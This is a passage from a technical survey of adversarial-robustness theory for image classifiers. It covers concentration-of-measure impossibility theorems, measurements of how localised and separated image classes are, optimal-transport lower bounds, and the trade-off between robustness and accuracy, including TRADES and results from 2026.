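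The theorem is also weak in the ℓ∞ norm, the one experimenters use most. The same formula applies, but an ℓ∞ budget is always below 1, and at ε = 8/255 the formula gives a negative number even for U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets in the cube do expand that slowly, so the weakness is not a defect of the proof. For example, suppose two classes each fill half of the cube, split where one particular value equals ½. A classifier that uses only this value is perfect, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change its output on about 6% of points. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.5 can change it on every point, because the attacker can apply the whole budget to that one value.

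Higher resolution does not make a task harder to solve robustly. Shafahi and colleagues enlarge images of handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a b×b block, which gives each image b² times as many values. They prove that the ℓ2 distance needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, as does the ℓ2 norm of the image. This holds because copying pixels or averaging blocks lets a robust classifier for one size work on the other. High dimension produces vulnerability only if the data spread out into the added dimensions.

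### Data from a smooth generator

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) modeled images differently. They assumed that a generator function g turns a list z of d random Gaussian numbers into a picture g(z), as many image-generating networks do. They also assumed that g is smooth. In the simplest version, g has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving z by a distance t moves the picture by at most Lt in the norm chosen for pictures.

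Any classifier of pictures then divides the Gaussian space of z into regions, one for each label, and the isoperimetric inequality applies there. If no label covers more than half of the probability, the share of pictures with an adversarial example within distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / (2L²))

For η = 2L this is 83%. If the generator's pictures are on average as long as z, their length is about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is then a fifth of a picture's length when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000. This ratio depends on d, the number of values the generator starts from, and not on the number of pixels it produces.

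The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it covers perfect classifiers too. The generator can also produce the altered picture. At least for data of this kind, this contradicts the idea that adversarial examples exist only because attacks push pictures into regions where natural pictures don't occur.

Fawzi and colleagues also derived an explanation for transfer, the tendency of one change to fool several networks. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the pictures, and neither gives any one label to more than 1/2 − δ of them, then a single change of length η fools both on the share given by the formula minus 2δ. With δ = 2%, a change of length 2L would still fool both classifiers on 79% of pictures.

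The flat boundary is again the best case. When a classifier divides the Gaussian space with one flat cut through the middle, only 4% of points are within 0.05 of the cut for d = 100. When a classifier colours the same space like a chessboard with cells of side 1, at least 99% of points are within 0.05 of a cell of the other colour. A classifier with fragmented regions can therefore be far more fragile than the theorem requires.

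Fawzi and colleagues estimated the bound for CIFAR-10 with a generator that has d = 100. It implies that for any classifier, a quarter of the pictures have an adversarial example within 10% of their length. For a picture of length 27.7, that is about 2.8, several times the usual perturbation budget of 0.5. The networks they tested were much less robust than the bound allows. For an adversarially trained network, a quarter of the pictures had adversarial examples within 0.2% of their length, a fiftieth of the bound. Part of the gap may come from their smoothness estimate, which they think is conservative. As it stands, the bound does not explain why current networks fail at such small distances.

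### Any space with concentration

Proofs for the sphere, the cube and the Gaussian each use an inequality specific to that space. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) showed that concentration alone is enough for such a proof. It defines α(b) as the largest share of the space that can be further than distance b from a set holding at least half of the probability. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs are within b of a misclassified input.

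The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at least half of the inputs were safe, meaning further than b₁ from every error. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b₁) of the space would be within b₁ of a safe input. But errors make up more than α(b₁) of the space, so at least one error would be within b₁ of a safe input, which is a contradiction. More than half of the inputs are therefore within b₁ of an error. By the definition of α again, an attacker who can move b₁ + b₂ can reach an error from all but a share α(b₂) of inputs.

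In many spaces α(b) is at most k₁·exp(−k₂b²n), where k₁ and k₂ are constants and the distances are scaled so that typical points are about 1 apart. Mathematicians call these spaces normal Lévy families. For a classifier with a fixed error rate on such a space, the required change shrinks as 1/√n. The sphere, the cube and the Gaussian are all examples. So is any distribution with n independent values, if distance is the share of values that differ. With 3,072 independent values and an error rate of 1%, changing 175 of them is enough to reach an error from 99.5% of inputs. (The pixels of a photograph are far from independent.)

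Mahloujifar and colleagues also applied the result to attacks on the training data. Independence is a more natural assumption there because developers usually treat training examples as independent draws. Suppose a deterministic training procedure uses 50,000 examples and has a 1% chance of producing a classifier that misclassifies a particular test picture. An attacker who sees the whole training set can raise that chance to 99% by replacing at most 679 examples with other correctly labeled ones.

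### Transport inequalities

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, put the assumption on each class separately, in the form of Talagrand's transport inequality. It relates two ways of comparing a class's distribution P with some other distribution Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how easily one could tell samples of Q from samples of P. The Wasserstein distance W₂(Q, P) is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The inequality requires that, for every Q,

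W₂(Q, P) ≤ σ · √(2 KL(Q‖P))

so that a distribution that is hard to tell from P is also close to it in distance. Dohmatob calls the constant σ the natural noise level of the class. For a Gaussian class it is the largest standard deviation in any direction.

Let Q be the class restricted to the points that the classifier gets wrong. If those points make up a share "err" of the class, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/err), so random points of the class can reach an error by moving a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2 ln(1/err)). With an error rate of 1%, this is about 3.0σ. By Dohmatob's theorem, once the budget exceeds this distance, robust accuracy on the class falls at least as fast as a bell curve. At the same 1% error rate, a budget of 6.1σ limits robust accuracy to at most about 1%.

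For a unit sphere, σ is about 1/√n, so the bound is 3.0/√n, compared with 2.33/√n from the exact calculation for a cap. For a uniform distribution over the unit cube, σ is at most 0.4 in any dimension, and for images from a generator with Lipschitz constant L, it is at most L. Dohmatob presents the earlier impossibility theorems as special cases. This is fair for the kinds of data they cover, but the theorems of Fawzi and colleagues and of Shafahi and colleagues still apply to a perfect classifier, whereas Dohmatob's bound becomes infinite because "err" is zero.

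Dohmatob's paper also includes a corollary that an ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget smaller by a factor of √n, but this cannot be right in general. Suppose a class is Gaussian with σ = 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and the classifier errs exactly when the first value exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. By the corollary, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11 would reduce robust accuracy to about 1%. But the attacker can raise the first value by at most 0.11, which leaves robust accuracy at nearly 99%.

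### How the theorems compare

| Result | Assumption about the data | Measure of a change | Definition of failure | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over a sphere of radius 1 | ℓ2 | Error region | With error rate μ, the average distance to an error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Pictures from a Gaussian source through a generator with Lipschitz constant L | Any norm in which the generator is smooth | Prediction change | At least 83% of pictures have an adversarial example within 2L, if no label covers more than half |
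| Shafahi and colleagues | Class density at most U in the unit cube | ℓ2 (other norms possible, but weak for ℓ∞) | Corrupted instance | All but a share U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the class is misclassified or within ε of another label |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any normal Lévy family | The distance that belongs to the space | Error region | With a fixed error rate, nearly all inputs are within a distance of order 1/√n of an error |
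| Dohmatob | Each class obeys a transport inequality with noise level σ | Distance within the space of the data, such as ℓ2 | Corrupted instance | Robust accuracy collapses once the budget exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/err)) |

Eliminating every error would in principle exempt a classifier from the theorems of Gilmer, Mahloujifar and Dohmatob, but not from those of Fawzi and Shafahi, which concern the places where the output changes. Any classifier that uses more than one label has such places.

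All five theorems prove that adversarial examples exist, but none provides a method for finding one. On the sphere, a typical point may be only 0.04 from the cap of errors, but the attacker has to move towards the pole. As with a linear score, a random step of the same length usually moves the point only about 1/55 as far in the right direction. The theorems do not identify the pole, and a real network's errors do not have such a simple shape. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later gave polynomial-time attacks for inputs with independent values. The running time of these attacks grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

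The theorems that apply to perfect classifiers also apply to people, because they cover anything that sorts images into classes. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if images came from a smooth generator with a very large number of inputs, small changes would fool people on most images too. If human vision resists small changes, as most work on adversarial examples assumes, then natural images cannot come from such a generator. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability ill-posed, since the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a proof that adversarial examples are not inevitable when the data in each class are sufficiently localised, meaning that most of their probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension.

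## Do real data meet the assumptions of the geometric theorems?

The bound for the cube guarantees nothing when the density cap U grows exponentially with the number of values, as it probably does for photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so photographs of cats fill only a tiny part of the cube, and the density of the class must be very high there.

### When a robust classifier can exist

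*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) formalises this objection by proving that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. A class is localised if some region of volume at most C·exp(−nε) holds at least 1 − δ of its probability.

Suppose that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and that a classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ against ℓ2 changes of length ε. It must do at least this well on one of the classes. Let A be the region where it outputs that class. An input is safe only if everything within ε of it is also in A, so at least 1 − δ of the class lies in a core of A that keeps a distance ε from the edge. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about volumes, limits the size of this core:

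Vol(core)^(1/n) ≤ Vol(A)^(1/n) − ε · Vol(ball)^(1/n)

Since A fits inside the ball, the right-hand side is at most (1 − ε) · Vol(A)^(1/n). Raising both sides to the power n gives Vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)^n · Vol(A), which is at most exp(−nε) · Vol(A).

For CIFAR-10, the smallest ball containing the cube has a radius of 27.7, so the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 becomes ε = 0.018 after rescaling. The core then has about 10^−24 of the volume of A, because in 3,072 dimensions any ball shrinks by this factor when its radius falls by 1.8%. The condition excludes little besides classes that spread almost evenly over their region.

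Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues add a condition on separation. Each class k needs a region S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Under these conditions, there is a classifier with an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ. It outputs k everywhere within ε of S_k, and the separation condition limits conflicts between these enlarged regions to at most a share γ of each class. If δ and γ are both 1%, the adversarial risk is at most 2%.

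They also constructed an example on the sphere where the earlier bound fails. Class 1 lies within a distance of 0.1 of a point P, and its density rises towards P so that the distances from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The density of class 1 has no upper limit, so U is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. A classifier that outputs class 1 within 0.1 of P and class 2 elsewhere is robust. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can change its output on a tenth of class 1, and on almost none of class 2, because in high dimension nearly all of class 2 is far from P.

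These results concern whether the classifier exists and do not provide a general method for finding it. Pal and colleagues point out that the results are compatible with proofs that finding one is computationally hard.

### How much of the cube do image classes fill?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure localisation in real images, using three data sets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten image generators, and the task is to identify the generator. They scaled down large pictures to vary the dimension without changing the content.

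For each class they took the smallest box that contains all of its pictures, with sides along the class's principal components (the perpendicular directions in which the pictures vary most, then next most, and so on). The volume-decay rate is

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

so the box has a volume of e^(−λn), and e^(−λ) is the typical length of a side. The average rate for VegSeed rose from 0.80 at 32×32 to 2.91 at 96×96. Over the same range, Food-30 went from 0.82 to 2.27 and ResynthDB from 1.28 to 2.70. A constant rate would already mean that the volume shrinks exponentially with dimension, and these rates increase.

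The effect on the cube bound follows by substitution. A class that fits in a box of volume e^(−λn) must have a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere, so U ≥ e^(λn). The probability that the theorem guarantees is then at most

1 − exp(λn − πε²) / (2πε)

This is negative unless πε² is roughly λn or more, which means that ε must exceed about √(λn/π). For the average VegSeed class, that gives the following:

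| Resolution | n | λ | Typical side of the box | Smallest useful ε | The same as a root-mean-square change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 28 | 0.50 |
| 48×48 | 6,912 | 1.34 | 0.26 | 54 | 0.65 |
| 64×64 | 12,288 | 1.82 | 0.16 | 84 | 0.76 |
| 96×96 | 27,648 | 2.91 | 0.05 | 160 | 0.96 |

At all four resolutions, the theorem starts to apply only when the attacker can turn any picture uniform grey. At the usual budget of 0.5, its lower bound on the probability for 32×32 pictures is about −10^1,066, so it guarantees nothing.

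The rates are rough. At 96×96, a box has a nonzero volume only if the class has more than 27,648 pictures, but VegSeed has 300 per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made 100 altered copies of each picture with flips, rotations, crops, filters and compression. As a result, many of the box's sides reflect the variety of these alterations more than that of the seeds, and the researchers call the copies a numerical device and not a faithful sample. The box is also too small in some places, because a finite sample misses unusual pictures, and too large in others, because most of the box probably contains no pictures of the class.

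These doubts don't change the conclusion about the cube bound, because it requires very little localisation. Most of the attacks in their experiments had a mean squared change of 10^−4 or less per value, and at that level any λ above about 0.0003 makes the bound useless. Even if the measured rates were a thousand times too high, the bound would still be useless.

They are much weaker evidence that a robust classifier exists. The box around the whole VegSeed data set at 96×96 has a rate of 2.31, compared with 2.91 for the average class, so most of the localisation is common to all the pictures and does not separate the classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test for separation, which they consider generally intractable for real images. Volume can also be misleading, because copying each pixel into a 2×2 block gives every class a volume of exactly zero without making the task harder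 or easier to solve robustly.

### Attacks at higher resolution

The same researchers then measured how large a change it takes to fool real networks. They trained 192 networks, covering four designs, four resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400, the three data sets, and four ways of training or defending a network: ordinary training, adversarial training, ordinary training with JPEG compression applied to each picture first, and ordinary training with a denoiser applied first. They ran a gradient attack on each picture until the label changed, and recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the pictures. The table compares the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions.

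| Data set | Mean squared change, 64×64 | Mean squared change, 400×400 | Typical change per value, in steps of 1/255 | Total ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10^−4 | 4.32 × 10^−5 | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.15 × 10^−4 | 5.66 × 10^−5 | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10^−5 | 3.28 × 10^−6 | 2.2 → 0.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of 15 for VegSeed, 6 for Food-30 and 22 for ResynthDB, so attacks were easier by this measure and less visible. Their total ℓ2 length rose, however, because a 400×400 picture has 39 times as many values, so attacks were harder when measured by total length.

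A limit on all classifiers is unlikely to explain the fall in robustness at higher resolution. A network for 256×256 pictures could average each 4×4 block and then classify the resulting 64×64 picture. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so fooling this network would take at least as large a mean squared change as fooling its 64×64 classifier. On VegSeed, the best 64×64 network withstood nine times the mean squared change that the best 256×256 network did. Averaging would probably reduce clean accuracy somewhat, but the comparison suggests that the extra vulnerability comes from how the networks use the additional pixels.

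The training settings may also contribute. Adversarial training used up to 200 attack steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If these sizes are ℓ2 lengths, as is usual for this attack, the total perturbation has a length of at most 2. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of length 2 changes each color value by 4.6/255 at 64×64 but only 0.7/255 at 400×400, so the high-resolution networks would have trained against fainter attacks.

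Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied attacks that must produce one particular wrong label. They extended the cube theorem to show that if every label covers at least 1% of the cube, forcing a chosen label adds at most about 1.2 to the ℓ2 distance in any dimension. This theorem also needs a density cap, so the same objection applies. In their experiments, forcing a chosen label on VegSeed took 3.8 times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack at 64×64 and 2.3 times at 400×400. The ratio fell similarly for Food-30, but for ResynthDB it was higher at 400×400 than at 64×64.

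They leave the cause of the vulnerability open. It could be high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data, or some property of neural networks.

### Estimating concentration from samples

The theorems based on error regions depend on how fast a set of errors expands, not on a density cap. This expansion is measured by the smallest share of pictures that can lie within ε of an error when a classifier errs on a share α of them. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated this from the pictures. For ℓ∞ budgets, they grouped the pictures into dense clusters, enclosed the clusters in boxes, and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They then counted the pictures within ε of that region.

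On CIFAR-10, a search at a perturbation size of 8/255 found an error region that held 5.9% of test pictures and grew to only 18.1%. A second search allowed a fairer comparison with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues by using a similar clean error. It gave a robust error of 29.2%, compared with 53.0% for the network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the gap was small enough to suggest that the network had nearly reached the limit.

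*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) overturned that suggestion by searching for error regions with a single flat boundary, w·x + b ≤ 0. Since w·x + b is a linear score, the formula for the largest shift an ℓ∞ attacker can cause also applies here, so it is easy to calculate exactly which pictures the attacker can move into the region. A good direction w is one along which pictures vary widely compared with this shift. One candidate is overall brightness, for which the error region would contain the darkest few percent of pictures.

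They first tested the method on Gaussian data with a known answer of 84.13%, and it gave 84.18%. The earlier method found no region that expanded to less than 100%. On real images the estimated limits dropped sharply:

| Data and budget | Method | Clean error | Lowest robust error found | Network used for comparison in 2019 (clean / robust error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Boxes | 14.2% | 29.2% | 12.7% / 53.0% |
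| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Boxes | 5.9% | 18.1% | as above |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Flat boundary | 5.2% | 6.3% | as above |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Boxes | 1.4% | 8.3% | 1.2% / 10.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Flat boundary | 1.3% | 1.8% | as above |

Each search covered only certain shapes and may have missed the best one, so apart from sampling error, the true minimum could be lower than these figures but not higher. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these data sets.

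This is convincing about concentration, but it does not show that anyone could build a classifier with a robust error of 6.3%. Such a classifier might, for example, be wrong on the darkest pictures and right on everything else, including every altered picture. The calculation uses the correct labels as given and does not account for how close the classes are to each other. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may not be learnable.

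### Pairs of pictures that an attacker can merge

Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, does take the labels into account. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse are within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move both to the midpoint, where no classifier can get both right. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, pair off as many such pictures as possible, using each only once. If k pictures from each class yield M pairs, every classifier has a robust error of at least M/(2k) on them. They proved that some classifier achieves this bound. The bound also applies to classifiers that make no errors on unaltered pictures.

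They used 2,000 training images from each of two classes. For ℓ∞ changes, the classes were so far apart that the bound was uninteresting, and Prescott and colleagues describe it as close to zero. The networks of 2019 were far from that bound, at the 53.0% given above for the full ten-class task. For ℓ2 changes, the two CIFAR-10 classes were better separated than the MNIST digits, because it took a much larger budget to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing. Yet adversarial training stopped converging at a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST.

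A lower bound of zero on the error may simply mean that the sample is sparse. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) tested this by replacing each picture with a small Gaussian cloud around it. The lower bound rose as the clouds widened.

Later work extended the method to more than two classes, where an attacker can sometimes reach the same point from three or more pictures. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) represents these conflicts as a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two items. The exact calculation takes too much computation in practice, so the paper also derives estimates that are faster to compute. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) found that leaving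 out conflicts among many classes at once loses little accuracy and makes the problem manageable.

### How far apart are the classes?

The bound is zero whenever no two pictures with different labels are within 2ε of each other, a condition that is easy to check. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest one with a different label. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 steps of 1/255. Between test and training pictures, it was 0.220. The usual attack budget is 8 steps, so moving two pictures toward each other closes the gap by at most 16. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they found a minimum of 0.094 after removing three bad examples out of 73,257, including a duplicate with conflicting labels.

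They also proved that separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists. If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest class. A picture starts at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a change of length less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27 steps, more than three times the budget.

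The proof requires the distance to the whole class, including every cat picture anyone might ever take. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements cover only the sampled pictures. With only a sample, the rule copies the label of the nearest known picture, and that label may be wrong for a new picture. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes this gap, in which a picture can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to any picture of its own class.

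Separation in the ℓ∞ norm is also easy to achieve. Two photographs count as 54 steps apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. If someone shuffled the labels in CIFAR-10, the classes would still be well separated except where there are near-duplicates, even though the task would be impossible to learn. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that the distance is also a poor guide to training. On CIFAR-10, the best overall accuracy came from training with changes less than a fifth as large as the separation would suggest.

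### Human vision as evidence

Pal and colleagues instead use evidence from human vision. People recognise objects in attacked images very well, though not perfectly, so a robust classifier for natural images apparently exists. If so, their theorem implies that natural images are localised. This argument avoids the problems of sampling and estimating volumes, and a single example is enough to prove that a robust classifier exists.

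The argument from human robustness is partly circular, however, because researchers choose perturbation budgets so that people still see the original object, and people also supply the correct labels. Nobody has attacked a person the way researchers attack a network, because nobody can compute the gradient of a brain. Most of the evidence about human robustness comes from changes designed to fool networks.

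A change designed for a particular person might do better. But if a faint change made people who looked carefully see a dog instead of a cat, it would be hard to argue that "cat" was still the right answer. Human vision is therefore good evidence that the labels of ordinary photographs are stable within the usual budgets, which is what a robust classifier needs. It doesn't provide this evidence for tasks at which people have no established skill. Identifying which of ten generators made a picture may be such a task. The best 400×400 network for that task failed on 90% of pictures after a typical change of half a step per value.

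## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

A robust classifier for ordinary photographs may well exist but still have to give up some accuracy on unaltered pictures. Networks trained for robustness usually lose some. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way, and it correctly classified 92.2% of unaltered test pictures but none under attack with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training at that budget raised robust accuracy to 41.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 79.6%. With a budget of 2/255, clean accuracy fell only to 89.6%, and on the MNIST digits at ε = 0.1 it did not fall.

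The loss of accuracy could be a weakness of the training method. Tsipras and colleagues argued that it might be unavoidable, and built an artificial task on which it provably is unavoidable.

### A task on which accuracy and robustness conflict

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise.
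- Each weak feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

Suppose η = 3/√d ≈ 0.054 and d = 3,071, which gives an input as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. The sign of this average matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. Training for clean accuracy alone therefore favours the weak features.

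An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η ≈ 0.108 can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This changes their mean from ηy to −ηy, and the sign of their average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature would have to move by more than 1 to change sign, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No combination of the features avoids the conflict. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as if they came from the opposite label. Any classifier's performance then depends on two rates:

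- q is how often it sides with x₁ when x₁ and the weak features come from different labels.
- r is how often it outputs the opposite label when they come from the same one.

On unaltered inputs, the weak features always come from the true label. The classifier errs at rate r when x₁ is right and at rate q when x₁ is wrong, so its clean error is δ = pr + (1 − p)q. Under attack, the weak features always come from the wrong label. The classifier is then correct at rate q when x₁ is right and at rate r when x₁ is wrong, which gives an accuracy of pq + (1 − p)r. Since p is at least ½, comparing the two sums term by term gives

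robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature. The most accurate classifier possible, which weighs all the features by their exact odds, is right on 99.95% of unaltered inputs and 0.6% of attacked ones. More training data cannot raise these limits, because they apply even to classifiers built with full knowledge of the distribution.

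Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the training method matters on this task. With a slightly larger η, a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, because after the attack they point to the wrong label on average. The resulting classifier reaches 95% on both measures. In a linear classifier for two MNIST digits, ordinary training similarly gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the budget.

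The bound depends on a large perturbation budget. An attacker who can move every weak feature by 2η can turn one class's weak features into the other's, and someone who knew the distribution would usually give the altered input the other label too. The theorem counts that label as an error because it uses the corrupted-instance definition. With a sixth of that budget, 0.018, the attacker shifts the average of the weak features by only one standard deviation, and the classifier that uses this average is still right on 97.7% of attacked inputs.

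### Ordinary error and boundary error

An input can fail under attack for two reasons. Either the classifier already gets it wrong, or the classifier gets it right but a change within the budget takes it across the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote this as an exact sum:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

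Natural error is the ordinary error on unaltered inputs. Boundary error is the share of inputs that are correctly classified but within reach of the boundary. Reducing one can increase the other, as in their example of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with labels that alternate in stripes of width ε:

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every stripe its correct label | 0% | 100% | 100% |
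| Always outputs "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Their training method, TRADES, assigns each kind of error its own term:

minimise over weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second compares the output on an altered picture with the output on the original, without using the label, and so pushes the boundary away from the data. Unlike in standard adversarial training, the developer can choose how much weight 1/λ to give to robustness. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255, Zhang and colleagues measured this effect:

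| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step attack) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight increased, each additional point of robust accuracy required a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range of weights. A larger CIFAR-10 network with a weight of 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under a similar attack.

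These figures show the trade-off for one training method, and another method might do better on both measures. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out a known weakness of TRADES, which trains the network to give similar outputs for the original and altered pictures even when the network misclassifies the original. A later method, MART, treats the misclassified pictures separately.

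### The reply from separated classes

In both artificial tasks, the perturbation budget is large enough to move an input from one class's region into the other's. Yang and colleagues argued that it is too small to do this with photographs. If the separation they measured holds for all images in each class, an accurate and robust classifier exists, and the observed loss of accuracy must come from the training methods.

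Their experiments support this explanation. Adversarial training, TRADES and a third robust method all performed much better on training pictures than on test pictures, both with and without attacks. This suggests that the networks had generalised poorly rather than reached a limit of the task. Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy for two of the methods and improved both clean and robust accuracy on test pictures.

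Yang and colleagues expect any closer pairs outside their samples to be too rare to matter on the test sets. But a sample can be misleading, as it would be for the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Among 50,000 inputs drawn from that task, the closest two with opposite labels would typically be about 3.8 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, because two inputs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of their thousands of random values. An attacker who moves both inputs can close a gap of at most 2ε ≈ 0.22. The sample would look far better separated than CIFAR-10, yet no classifier for the task is both highly accurate and robust.

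Tsipras and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it with the full data sets. If poor generalisation fully explained this loss, it should shrink as data are added, although robust training may need far more data than these sets contain.

The two positions are partly compatible. Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, present networks may get part of their accuracy from weak features, and would lose that part when training removes those features. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people score below networks on some benchmarks because people ignore such features.

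Yang and colleagues recommend training that keeps the network's output from changing quickly near the data. Some methods go further and limit the Lipschitz constant of every layer, which restricts how quickly the output can change anywhere. Bastounis and colleagues warn that such a constraint must reduce accuracy in some scenarios. This is consistent with the theorem about separated classes, which requires the output to change slowly only near the data, so the network can still change its answer in the empty space between classes.

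### Two results from 2026

Two papers from 2026 on how the loss of accuracy depends on the budget appear at first to disagree. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, found that a robust classifier need not lose much accuracy. For a task with two classes, they compared the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on unaltered inputs, with the classifier that has the lowest possible robust error. Either may have a decision boundary of any shape.

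Their theorem bounds the Hausdorff distance between the regions that the two classifiers assign to a class. This is the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, it is at most

- C√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners
- Cε if the Bayes boundary is smooth

where C does not depend on the budget. Morris and colleagues call this distance "geometric accuracy", but it is not an error rate. The loss in ordinary accuracy should be smaller. Near the Bayes boundary both labels are almost equally likely, so choosing the wrong one there costs little. If the boundary moves by a small distance w, the share of affected inputs is proportional to w, and so is the average cost of each change. The extra error is therefore of order w², which is ε² for a smooth boundary and ε for one with corners.

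They contrast their result with earlier proofs of a conflict for simple families of classifiers, such as linear ones. Preetum Nakkiran had proposed that robustness conflicts with simplicity, not with accuracy. His proposal cannot explain the conflict in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because their bound covers classifiers of any complexity. The more important difference is that the bound of Tsipras and colleagues requires a budget of at least 2η, whereas the theorem of Morris and colleagues is informative when the budget is small compared with the features of the distribution.

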